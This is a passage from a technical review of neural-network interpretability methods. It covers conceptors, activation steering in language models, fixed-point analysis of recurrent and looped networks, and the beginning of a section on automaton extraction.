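All four methods did far better than random clusters. They differed in mutual information in an analysis of variance (F(3, 57) = 8.57, p < 0.001), but no pair differed significantly in a follow-up Tukey test. Their accuracy did not differ significantly (F(3, 57) = 1.19, p = 0.32). Conceptors therefore had no demonstrable advantage over simple averages. Clustering the acoustic features without a network worked equally well. The clusters seem to reflect similarities among the sounds, which an untrained reservoir passes on. Peters suspects that conceptors would do better on trained networks, whose states may contain categories that are not obvious in the input, but did not test this.

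To build the hierarchy, Peters returned to the labelled data and clustered 39 conceptors, one per class, using 1 minus their similarity as the distance. The tree's main split separated consonants from vowels. Among the consonants, one branch held sounds made with friction, such as /f/, /s/ and "ch", and another held stops such as /p/ and /t/ and nasals such as /m/. The vowel branch showed no clear relation to tongue position. To match the tree to the phonetic categories, Peters moved some fricatives between neighbouring branches and put sounds such as /l/, /r/ and /w/, which did not share a single branch, into their own group.

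Peters calls the hierarchy significantly meaningful to humans, but the significance tests covered only the flat clusters. For the tree, Peters judged the match by eye, after moving the sounds that did not fit. A split this close to the one between consonants and vowels is unlikely to be an accident, so the conceptors seem to capture phonetic similarity. Still, the two main branches were only about 0.015 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tree depends on small differences between nearly identical conceptors.

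The tree also shows similarity rather than abstraction. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two conceptors is more general, and the upper nodes are lists of phonemes with no conceptors of their own. In the only direct comparison of the two approaches, Peters informally tried the graded ordering from Mossakowski and colleagues as the distance, and the resulting trees seemed less meaningful.

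Signal strength may be part of the reason. Peters noticed that the sum of the gains differed between phonemes, possibly because some sounds are louder, and adjusted every conceptor's aperture to make the sums equal. This raised classification accuracy by only 0.1%. The same adjustment would eliminate the ordering, because no phoneme could then lie above or below any other, as happens when all clouds are rescaled to equal strength.

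### Words in BERT

Words are a better test of abstraction because people agree that an apple is a fruit. In *Nested State Clouds*, another bachelor's thesis supervised by Jaeger, Bricman looked for such relations in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT represents each word in its context by a vector of 768 numbers. Bricman picked 100 words, collected the vectors from BERT's last layer for their occurrences in 11,038 books, dropped words that occurred fewer than 768 times, and computed a conceptor for each remaining word. Bricman expected the cloud of vectors for "fruit" to enclose the cloud for "apple", because "fruit" occurs in sentences about apples, bananas and so on.

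Bricman considers it extremely unlikely that the exact ordering would hold for such data, and instead measured abstraction by the average eigenvalue of C₁ − C₂. For "vegetable" minus "carrot", the average was positive, although many eigenvalues were negative. Bricman then used a search algorithm to look for a graph of links from general to specific words. The score rewarded links with large positive averages and penalised graphs with many links, numbers of children far from three, or numbers of parents far from one.

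On small sets of words, the graphs were mostly sensible. "Apple" came under "fruit", "orange juice" under "juice", and "onion" under "vegetable", which came under "food". But "carrot" and "potato" came directly under "food". With more than a handful of words, Bricman found it extremely difficult to get sensible graphs, and had to set the weights of the score by hand. The thesis does not compare its graphs with a reference such as WordNet, a large hand-built hierarchy of English words.

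The average eigenvalue is a weaker measure than it looks. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, so for N dimensions

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i(C_1 - C_2) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_1)}{N} - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_2)}{N}$$

which is simply the difference between the two quotas. A word with a larger quota therefore counts as more abstract than any word with a smaller one, even if their clouds have almost no directions in common. For example, diag(0.9, 0.1) counts as more abstract than diag(0.1, 0.8), by 0.05.

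The consequences for the graph are worse. Write q for the quota of a word. Linking "fruit" to "apple" and "juice" to "orange juice" earns a reward proportional to

$$(q_{fruit} - q_{apple}) + (q_{juice} - q_{orange\ juice})$$

Swapping the two children, so that "orange juice" comes under "fruit" and "apple" under "juice", changes neither the sum nor the numbers of links, children and parents. The right and wrong graphs therefore get the same score. The score depends only on how many children and parents each word has, not on which words they are. Correct pairings in the small graphs must be due partly to luck, or to a choice of words that allowed few wrong pairings. "Carrot" is misplaced for a similar reason. Because "food" has a larger quota than "vegetable", a link from "food" to "carrot" always adds more to the score than a link from "vegetable" to "carrot".

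The remaining finding is that general words such as "fruit" had larger quotas than specific ones such as "apple". A large quota could reflect ambiguity as easily as abstraction. General words may well occur in more varied contexts, but ambiguous words do too. For example, Bricman found three clusters in the cloud for "plant", corresponding to vegetation, the act of planting, and factories. Splitting words into separate senses by k-means made the graphs worse. The largest-excess measure of subsumption would at least compare the clouds direction by direction, but Bricman did not try it.

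### From reservoirs to transformers

BERT is a transformer, as are the models in all the later experiments. A transformer has no exact counterpart to the single hidden state that a recurrent network updates at each step. Each token has its own vector at each layer, and researchers collect these vectors from many sentences to form a cloud. The formulas for conceptors, quotas and logical operations still apply, since they need only a set of vectors.

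Recall is harder to carry over to transformers, because it relies on feeding the filtered state back into the network. In a transformer, researchers multiply the vectors at one layer by the conceptor, and this affects later tokens only through the stored attention keys and values and the words the model has already written. They call this steering, though they usually steer by adding a fixed vector to the activations instead of multiplying them by a matrix.

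Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, compared the two methods on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They gave the model lists of word pairs that demonstrated a task, such as "hot:cold" for antonyms, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each list. They averaged these vectors to get the vector to add, and computed the conceptor from their correlation matrix. They then gave the model a new word without any demonstration, applied either the added vector or the conceptor, and checked whether the model performed the task. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy at the best layer and settings for each method, with and without mean-centring, which removes a general average activation from the calculation.

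| Task | Added vector | Added vector, centred | Conceptor | Conceptor, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalise the word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Conceptors outperformed vectors on every task, even when the vectors were centred, although centring roughly halved the gap for capitals. Conceptors have one more setting to tune, the aperture, but a value of 0.1 was at or near the best throughout, so the extra tuning probably does not explain the difference. The result is causal evidence that the region described by a conceptor matters for the task.

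Postmus and Abreu also tried AND on three tasks that combine two simpler ones, such as translating a word into French and giving its antonym. The AND of two conceptors always lies below both in the ordering, so the experiment tests whether moving down the hierarchy makes the behaviour more specific. AND performed better than the average of the simpler tasks' steering vectors on all three tasks, but on two of them it performed worse than a single steering vector computed from examples of the combined task. Postmus and Abreu did not report a direct test of the ordering, which would compute a conceptor from those same examples and check whether it lies below the conceptors of the two simpler tasks.

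### Pooling opposite examples

Sentiment forms a very small hierarchy, with positive and negative sentiment as the two children of one parent. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) built the parent by pooling activations from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. They did the same for political leaning (left and right) and for depressed and healthy language, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model.

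They then compared the pooled cloud with the mean difference, the vector from the average of one pole to the average of the other, which many steering methods use. For sentiment in the Gemma models, the ten main directions of the pooled cloud contained at least 95% of the mean difference, measured by squared length, while those of either pole alone contained about 10%. The pattern was the same for depression in Gemma but weaker for political leaning and in Qwen.

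A conceptor cannot do everything an added vector can, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues infer that it can. Adding a vector can turn a negative state into a positive one, whereas a conceptor only rescales the state's existing components, so a negative component along any of its axes stays negative. The pooled conceptor therefore describes sentiment in general and cannot by itself select positive or negative sentiment.

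The same group examined the pooling advantage more closely in a second paper. In Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, the question is where the advantage comes from. Let R₊ and R₋ be the covariance matrices of the two poles, each computed around its own average, and let δ be the mean difference. If both poles have equal weight, pooling them and subtracting the overall average gives

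$$R_{pool} = \tfrac{1}{2}R_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}R_- + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^\top$$

The last term adds activity along the mean difference, and a fit to the positive pole around its own average lacks it. If we instead measure the positive states from the midpoint between the poles, their average is δ/2 from the centre and their matrix becomes R₊ + ¼δδᵀ, which has the same last term as the pooled matrix. If this term is what makes pooling useful, using the midpoint as the centre for both fits should remove most of the benefit of pooling.

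It did. The team fitted pooled and single-pole clouds of equal size in five models and measured how much of the mean difference in a new group of texts the 20 main directions contained. The results for sentiment, in per cent, were:

| Model | Own centre: pooled | Positive | Negative | Shared centre: pooled | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.5 | 52.3 | 48.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
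| Gemma 2 9B | 74.3 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42.7 | 21.8 | 11.4 | 42.7 | 48.3 | 49.6 |

Across the 15 combinations of model and concept, pooling beat the positive pole in all 15 and the negative pole in 14 when each fit used its own centre. With a shared centre, it beat them in only 4 and 6, respectively. Most of the advantage therefore came from the location of the other pole's average, and little came from the spread of its states. The table also shows that when the test texts came from a new source, the share in the Gemma models was about 75%, below the 95% figure, even with twice as many directions.

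The ordering also depends on centring. Only when all clouds are measured from the same origin is it guaranteed that a pooled category cannot lie above all its members unless they share one matrix. If each member is measured from its own average, the pooled matrix gains the term ¼δδᵀ. Two clouds with the same shape but different averages then have R₊ = R₋, and the pooled conceptor lies above both. If the clouds have different shapes, it may still not lie above both. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues prove a weaker result that always holds: the centred pooled conceptor equals the average of the two pole conceptors plus two corrections with no negative eigenvalues. The parent is therefore above the average of its children in the Löwner ordering. This is true of any two clouds, including random ones, so finding it in a language model would not be evidence of how the model organises concepts.

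### Size and overlap

Both papers also use the quota but draw different conclusions. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* reports that the quota correlated with probe accuracy across layers, by as much as 0.96, and recommends using it to choose the layer to steer. The correlation nearly vanished on a clinical dataset in two of the three models, where the probes did little better than chance at every layer. In the second paper, the correlation was positive in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but the team warns that this does not make the quota reliable for choosing layers.

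The first paper also treats the size of a conceptor as a measure of its concept's complexity. In the smaller Gemma model, the gains added up to 196.4 for sentiment, 197.3 for political leaning and 197.8 for depression. But 200 sentences can fill at most 200 directions, so all three totals were near the maximum, and the number of sentences largely determined them. Ranking concepts by these totals would repeat the problem with Bricman's measure.

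Overlap compares directions instead of sizes, using the average squared cosine between two sets of main directions. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular sets to 1 for identical ones. With 20 directions per concept, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found overlaps of 0.22 to 0.33 between sentiment and depression, depending on the model. Political leaning overlapped with the other two by 0.04 to 0.18. Random sets of 20 directions in models of this size would overlap by less than 0.01 on average. Of the three pairs, sentiment and depression overlapped most at all 168 layers the team examined, as might be expected, since both involve emotional tone.

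This is good evidence that similar concepts share directions, but again it doesn't show that one concept is more general than another. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't distinguish the general concept from the specific one. Every concept also gets the same number of directions, 20, so one concept's set can contain another's only if the two sets are identical.

Overlap between concepts predicts how removing one affects the others. According to the second paper's geometry, deleting the 20 political directions would leave 82 to 97% of the squared length along the main directions of the other two concepts, while deleting sentiment would leave only 67 to 78% for depression. Such side effects are relevant to debiasing, in which researchers compute a conceptor from, say, words associated with gender and multiply the model's vectors by its negation. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues list several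 variants. Karve and colleagues applied the method to word vectors in 2019. Sedoc and Ungar joined the conceptors of several word lists with OR, which in effect combines narrow categories into a broader one to remove. Yifei and colleagues extended the method to BERT and GPT and used AND for biases that involve two attributes at once. In all these cases, the researchers impose the logical structure on the model through their formulas.

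### Logical combinations and generated text

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested logical combinations by measuring their effect on behaviour. They gave the smaller Gemma model 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. In each question, one answer expressed both concepts, two expressed one concept each, and the fourth was neutral. The overlap was about 0.19 for the first pair, political leaning and sentiment, and about 0.50 for the second, opinions on abortion and on LGBTQ rights.

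| Pair | Intervention | Answer measured | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political and sentiment | AND | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Political and sentiment | Sentiment AND NOT political | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | AND | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | LGBTQ rights only | 0.31 | 0.22 |

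All the changes went in the predicted direction. The last row is the most convincing, because the probability of the answer that NOT should suppress fell by nearly a third. The table does not support the team's claim that AND needs concepts with substantial overlap. AND raised the probability of the combined answer by 0.06 for the pair with little overlap and by 0.05 for the pair with much more, although the model did not choose that answer more often for the first pair. These are small shifts in one model, and the team reports the best settings for each method, which tends to exaggerate them.

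In open-ended writing, the same team scored how often a steered answer expressed the concept more strongly than the unsteered one, using 500 new prompts for each concept. For sentiment in the smaller Gemma model, the rate was 68% with conceptors and 56% with either kind of added vector. For political leaning and depression, conceptors scored between 53 and 60% in the two Gemma models, only slightly ahead of the added vectors. But conceptors were more stable. When the team blended the filtered activation with the original, 13% of the settings produced abnormally long, repetitive text, compared with 30% and 58% for the two kinds of added vector. Replacing the activation entirely raised the figure for conceptors to 38%.

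The second paper includes a larger comparison on five models, in which an AI judge compared steered and unsteered answers and ties did not count as wins. Full conceptors won 47.1% of the time, a fixed mean-difference vector won 13.4%, and instructing the model to express the concept more strongly won 74.4%. A conceptor reduced to its single strongest direction won 50.1%, slightly more than the full conceptor. In the same models, 20 directions preserved much more of the variation among states than one did. The additional directions therefore made the description more complete but did not make steering more effective, and some of them may reflect topic or wording instead of the concept.

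### Evidence that a network uses the hierarchy

None of these experiments shows that a network uses an abstraction hierarchy. Peters's reservoir was untrained and had no output weights, so it had no behaviour for a hierarchy to affect. Bricman read vectors from BERT without changing them. The steering experiments changed activations, and their results support the claim that certain directions affect behaviour, but they tested only single concepts or combinations that the researchers had constructed.

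A test of the hierarchy itself would need a prediction that follows from the asymmetry of abstraction but not from similarity alone. Suppose that "vegetable" fills directions 1 and 2 of a network's state space, "carrot" fills direction 1, and "onion" fills direction 2. Deleting the "carrot" direction should then damage the network's answers about carrots but not onions, while deleting both "vegetable" directions should damage its answers about both. If the conceptors captured only similarity, there would be no reason to expect this difference between "vegetable" and "carrot".

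The experiment would need two controls. The first is to delete an equal number of directions belonging to an unrelated word, because "vegetable" fills more directions than "carrot", and deleting more of a state does more damage whatever the directions mean. The second is to compare the clouds at several apertures and with the average subtracted, because a stronger signal can raise a concept in the ordering. BERT and Bricman's words would be enough for a first attempt.

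## Fixed points and trajectories as explanations

Fixed-point analysis starts from a network's update rule, unlike a conceptor, which ignores the order of the network's states. It treats the network as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point through state space, and looks for places where the motion stops or nearly stops. The motion around these places indicates where a nearby state will go next.

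### Finding where the motion stops

Write F(x) for the state that follows x when the input stays constant, usually at zero. A fixed point is a state with F(x) = x. Running a network until it settles finds only stable fixed points. To find the unstable ones as well, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, search for states with a low value of

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert F(x) - x \rvert^2$$

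which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. They wrote q for networks in continuous time, and this is the version for discrete steps.

The search begins from many states recorded while the network does its task. From each one, an optimiser adjusts x to lower q, and the analyst keeps the result if q falls below a threshold. The analyst then linearises the network at each point kept, using the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later. For the tanh network, J = diag(1 − x*²) W at a fixed point x*, and a small displacement δ becomes Jδ after one step. Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of J by the eigenvalue λ, so the displacement shrinks if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1. A negative eigenvalue makes it switch sides at each step, and a complex pair of eigenvalues makes it rotate.

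A single unit with the rule x → tanh(2x) has fixed points at 0, 0.957 and −0.957. The Jacobian here is just the slope, which equals 2(1 − x²) at a fixed point. At 0 the slope is 2, so small displacements double at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.957 the slope is 0.17, so small displacements shrink to about a sixth at each step and both points are stable. Starting from 0.1, the network moves through 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 towards 0.957. Minimising q from the same start leads instead to 0, which the network would never reach from there.

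This unit is a one-bit memory. With an input p, the rule becomes x → tanh(2x + p). If the state starts at 0.957, a single pulse of −1 moves it to 0.72, from which it returns to 0.957. A pulse below about −1.9 pushes the state past the unstable point at 0, which is the boundary between the two memories, and it settles at −0.957. A conceptor cannot distinguish these memories because they are mirror images.

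### Attractors, saddles and slow points

An attractor is a state or set of states to which nearby states return. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A saddle is a fixed point where displacements shrink in some directions and grow in others. Adding a second unit with the rule x₂ → tanh(0.5x₂) to the one-bit memory makes the origin a saddle with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5. States near the boundary between the two basins first approach the origin, then move away towards one memory or the other.

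A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points, so it can store a quantity instead of a bit. Suppose a linear network keeps all of its first unit's activity at each step and half of its second unit's activity, so that every state (a, 0) is a fixed point. If each favourable word adds (0.2, 0.4) to the state and each unfavourable word subtracts it, the first unit keeps a running total, while each word's effect on the second soon fades.

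If the first unit keeps only 99.9% of its activity per step, (0, 0) is the only fixed point. The other states on the line are slow points, where q is small but not zero. Over 100 words the total fades by about 10%, so for a short text these slow points behave almost like fixed points. An eigenvalue λ has a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| steps, which is about 1,000 here.

A slow point can also remain where a fixed point has disappeared. With a constant input above about 0.53, the one-bit memory no longer has a fixed point on the negative side. At an input of 0.54, a state that starts at −0.957 still takes about 40 steps to cross zero, compared with three at an input of 1. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) calls such a point a ghost if the motion is stable in every direction except the slow one, so that nearby states converge onto a single slow path.

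Linearisation is least reliable where memory is longest, which is where eigenvalues have magnitudes close to 1. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) note in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* that the theorem justifying linearisation requires that no eigenvalue have a magnitude of exactly 1. Without this condition, two systems can have the same linearisation but behave differently. The rules x → x − x³ and x → x + x³ both have a slope of 1 at zero, but small displacements shrink under the first and grow under the second.

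### From memory bits to sentiment

Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network to remember three bits, each set by pulses on its own input. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test the role of one saddle, they gradually strengthened a pulse meant to flip a bit. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until one was strong enough to move it to the other memory. Changing the input is a causal test of the boundary between the two memories, although they did not edit the state directly.

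*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early application of fixed-point analysis to language. The researchers trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Positive words pushed the network's state one way along the curve, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, much longer than the average review of 175 words, so the network was in effect counting positive and negative words.

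Counting ignores word order, so it cannot explain how a network might handle "not bad". The LSTM classified 95.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.4% for a classifier that ignores word order, so the LSTM may also use some other mechanism. On IMDB film reviews, the simpler classifier was more accurate than all four networks.

The linearised network predicted the next state with an error of about 10% when it started each step from the true state. Over whole documents the errors built up, and the linearised network classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor classification came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself. The line attractor therefore describes well what the network accumulates, but the linearised equations are not a faithful replacement for the network.

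### Networks that imitate hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each of which emits symbols with its own probabilities. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from such models. The simplest model had two states, each of which almost always emitted its own symbol, and a 5% chance of switching at each step. The others had up to five states, arranged in a chain, in a ring or with every state connected to every other. The networks received only random noise as input, and the team focused on networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs.

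Without noise, every network settled at a single fixed point, so the networks did not have a separate attractor for each hidden state, with noise moving them from one to another. With noise, the network's state circulated around a closed orbit, and stronger noise made the orbit wider.

The lack of separate attractors partly follows from the update rule, h(n+1) = ReLU(W h(n) + W_in p(n)), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Without input, doubling the state doubles the next state. If a non-zero state were a fixed point, all its positive multiples would be fixed points too, so the network cannot have two isolated memories like ±0.957. If it has only one fixed point, that point must be the zero state, where ReLU has no single slope to use in a linearisation. Torre and colleagues say that linearising around the fixed point gives limited insight.

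The team divided the orbit by how long the network would take, on average, to change its most likely output. In clusters this took more than eight steps, and in transitions fewer than two. Between them were kick-zones, where a few directions were unstable. The team then restarted the network from the same state with different noise. Runs from a cluster spread apart, while runs from a transition stayed together. The network therefore leaves a cluster at a random time but follows a nearly deterministic path to the next.

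In the network trained on the two-state model, two groups of three units, called kick neurons, started the switches, one for each direction. Their summed input was strongly negative when the network's state was in a cluster, near zero in a kick-zone and positive during a transition, so ReLU kept their output at zero until noise pushed the input above zero. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulated the noise. Each population excited itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibited the other population and the other group.

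To test this circuit, the team silenced a group of kick neurons or removed the noise reaching its population. Either change trapped the network in its current cluster. Doubling the kick neurons' activity or the noise sent the state past the opposite cluster. The same changes to units outside the noise-accumulating populations left switching intact. This is strong causal evidence because the interventions had different predicted effects and the changes to other units served as a control.

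The clusters do not always correspond to the hidden states, so counting them can give the wrong number of states. For chains of three to five hidden states, the networks formed no more slow regions than for chains of two, and produced the intermediate probabilities through the angle between the orbit and the output weights.

### Intent detection

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues studied networks that identify the purpose, or intent, of a request such as "play twenties on Groove Shark". Their first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents of roughly equal frequency. As a network processed a sentence, its state moved outwards from the origin, and the final states formed seven compact clusters. The output weights for each intent pointed towards the centre of its cluster, with an average cosine of at least 0.93.

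The fixed points did not match the clusters. From more than 25,000 starting states, the search found three to five attractors, depending on the network, and 4 to 16 saddles. That is too few attractors for each of the seven intents to have its own. The classification depends on where the state is when the sentence ends, while the attractors show only where it would go if the network kept running without more words.

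The second dataset, ATIS, contains real questions about air travel, nearly three-quarters of which have the intent "flight". A 64-unit GRU classified 93.7% of the test questions correctly, but always answering "flight" would have been right for 71%. To explain the failures on rare intents, the team measured two properties of the network's final states. Separation ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the final states for one intent lie closer to each other than to those for the nearest other intent. Alignment is the cosine similarity between an intent's output weights and the centre of its final states. The F1 score for an intent combines the share of its questions that the network identifies with the share of the network's predictions of that intent that are correct.

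| Intent | Training questions | Test questions | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The network separated the flight-number questions well from other intents, but its output weights were poorly aligned with them. For meals, both separation and alignment were poor. Distinguishing these faults is useful because they might need different remedies. However, "quantity" scored well on both measures and still had a low F1, because the network also gave that label to questions with other intents. Most rare intents also had fewer than a dozen test questions. Separation and alignment describe final states, so this part of the explanation is static, and the team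 did not test it by changing any states.

### Language models that loop their layers

A looped language model applies the same stack of transformer layers to a text several times before it predicts the next word. The vectors at all token positions form its state, and each loop is one step. The text stays the same during the loops, so assuming constant input is more natural here than for a network that reads a new word at every step.

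In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro kept drifting. Each layer in the loop had its own fixed point, so the state repeated the same path through the layers. In Huginn, only about 0.02% of tokens behaved differently, for example by orbiting, and a long system prompt raised this to 0.14%. The exact figures depend on thresholds that the team chose by eye.

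Blayney and colleagues also tested stability by training small versions of Parcae in which a number, ρ, set how much of the old state each loop carried over. Training used at most 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the models predicted text equally well when run for longer. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions became worse.

Tokens do not all settle at once. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled when its vector changes by less than 2% per loop, and finds that later tokens can settle before earlier ones. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets a fixed point as the completion of reasoning. This is reasonable if "completion" means only that further loops change nothing, since a model can also settle on a wrong answer. A model also might not settle. *Solve the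 Loop* (2026) proves that the distance to a fixed point shrinks geometrically with each loop under a local condition, which a given trained model may not satisfy.

Park and Rusch (2026) ran the most precise causal test, in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*. They studied two models that solve puzzles by looping. Near a solution, the state of the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model jumped from side to side, and that of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model spiralled. Park and Rusch suspected that these slowly fading oscillations delayed the rest of the state. For example, a component multiplied by −0.95 at each step takes 90 steps to shrink to 1% of its size, while one multiplied by 0.5 takes seven. If the first drives the second, the second takes about as long as the first.

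They split the state's displacement from the fixed point into the oscillation and the remainder, then halved or removed the oscillation once and let the original model continue. They used only the Jacobian to predict how the remainder would respond and how many steps the change would save, and the measurements closely matched both predictions. In the first model, removing the oscillation near the solution left the answer unchanged. Suppressing it persistently before the answer had stabilised made performance worse. Oscillation can therefore be useful early in a computation but only slow it down at the end.

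### Where fixed points are a poor guide

Most searches for fixed points set the input to zero, but a network reading text receives a new word at every step. The input can change which fixed points exist. In the one-bit memory, for example, a constant input of 1 removes a fixed point that exists at zero input. Zero was a fair choice for the sentiment networks because the average word vector was almost zero and linearising around that average gave the same results. A strong or unusual word may still push a network into a region that the zero-input map describes badly. The criterion for slow points in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) is that the drift at the point should be much smaller than the movement the linear term predicts.

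A tanh network with constant input always has at least one fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, because its update rule is continuous and maps the cube of possible states into itself. A network whose state can grow without limit, such as one that adds 1 at every step, may have none. Even when a fixed point exists, it may be unstable and far from any state the network visits, though it is sometimes still informative. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. Every oscillation had an unstable fixed point at its centre, and the eigenvalues there predicted its frequency. The noise-driven orbits of Torre and colleagues had no such informative centre.

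High-dimensional networks can have too many fixed points to list usefully. *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space* (2024) studies random networks and finds that the number of fixed points rises sharply once the connections are strong enough for chaos. A complete list would then be as hard to interpret as the weights, so the paper gives a statistical description of the region that contains the points. The search is also not guaranteed to find every fixed point. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting states for each of two rhythms, which may be enough for a local question but would be too few to map the whole state space.

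### The same dynamics in different states

Some networks with many units follow very simple dynamics. Let s be any pattern of N values, each 1 or −1, and set the connections to W = (2/N) s sᵀ. This matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Define κ = sᵀx/N, which measures how closely the state matches the pattern. With no input or bias, the tanh update gives

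$$x(n+1) = s \tanh(2\kappa(n)), \qquad \kappa(n+1) = \tanh(2\kappa(n))$$

The whole network acts as the same one-bit memory as before, with stable states at ±0.957 s. Every unit takes part in both memories, but the single number κ completely describes the network's motion. Choosing a different pattern s changes the directions of the memories but not the rule for κ. For networks of slightly higher rank, a few such numbers describe the motion. Torre and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained without a restriction on rank may also rely on a low-rank part of their weights.

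Trained networks show a similar contrast between dynamics and geometry. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks of four types on each of three tasks. When they compared the networks' states using a measure that allows for linear transformations, the results depended strongly on network type, and a trained network could resemble an untrained one of its own type more than a trained one of another type. For the three-bit memory task, they also drew a graph of each network, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. These graphs were very similar across types. However, the comparison excluded the less than 10% of networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number.

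Networks can also solve the same task with different dynamics. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports networks that did so with different eigenvalues, some by settling at fixed points and others by oscillating.

### Dynamics without names

A map of fixed points can explain why a weak pulse leaves a memory intact, how long a word's influence lasts and why one more loop changes nothing. A set of states alone cannot explain any of these. However, the map does not show what its parts mean. In the three-bit memory, each attractor can be labeled from the outputs, and in the sentiment networks, the two ends of the line can be labeled from the words and the output weights. The three to five attractors in the intent networks have no such labels, and neither do most of the saddles.

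The map also does not identify which units or connections produce the motion. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the motor cortex of mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. So one hemisphere could restore the other's activity, which an attractor fitted to either hemisphere's activity alone would not have shown.

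## Extracting automata and rules from hidden states

Automaton extraction replaces a network with a small discrete machine whose states a person can inspect one at a time and often name. These states usually correspond to the network's stable points, because hidden states that converge to the same stable point tend to behave alike.

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. A transition function δ(s, a) gives the next state when the machine is in state s and reads symbol a. Each state also has an output, such as "accept" or "reject". A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

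A standard example is parity, where the machine accepts a string of 0s and 1s if it contains an even number of 1s. Two states are enough:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Accept | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Reject | Odd | Even |

A small change turns the earlier one-bit memory into a parity network. On a 0, the state x becomes tanh(2x), and on a 1 it becomes tanh(−2x), so a positive state means an even number of 1s and a negative state means an odd number. This is a second-order network, meaning its update multiplies the state by the input instead of adding the two. Starting from 0.3, the string 0 leads to 0.54, 00 to 0.79, and 1 to −0.54. The magnitude depends on the length of the string, so the unit can take infinitely many values, but only the sign encodes parity.

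### Cutting the state space into cells

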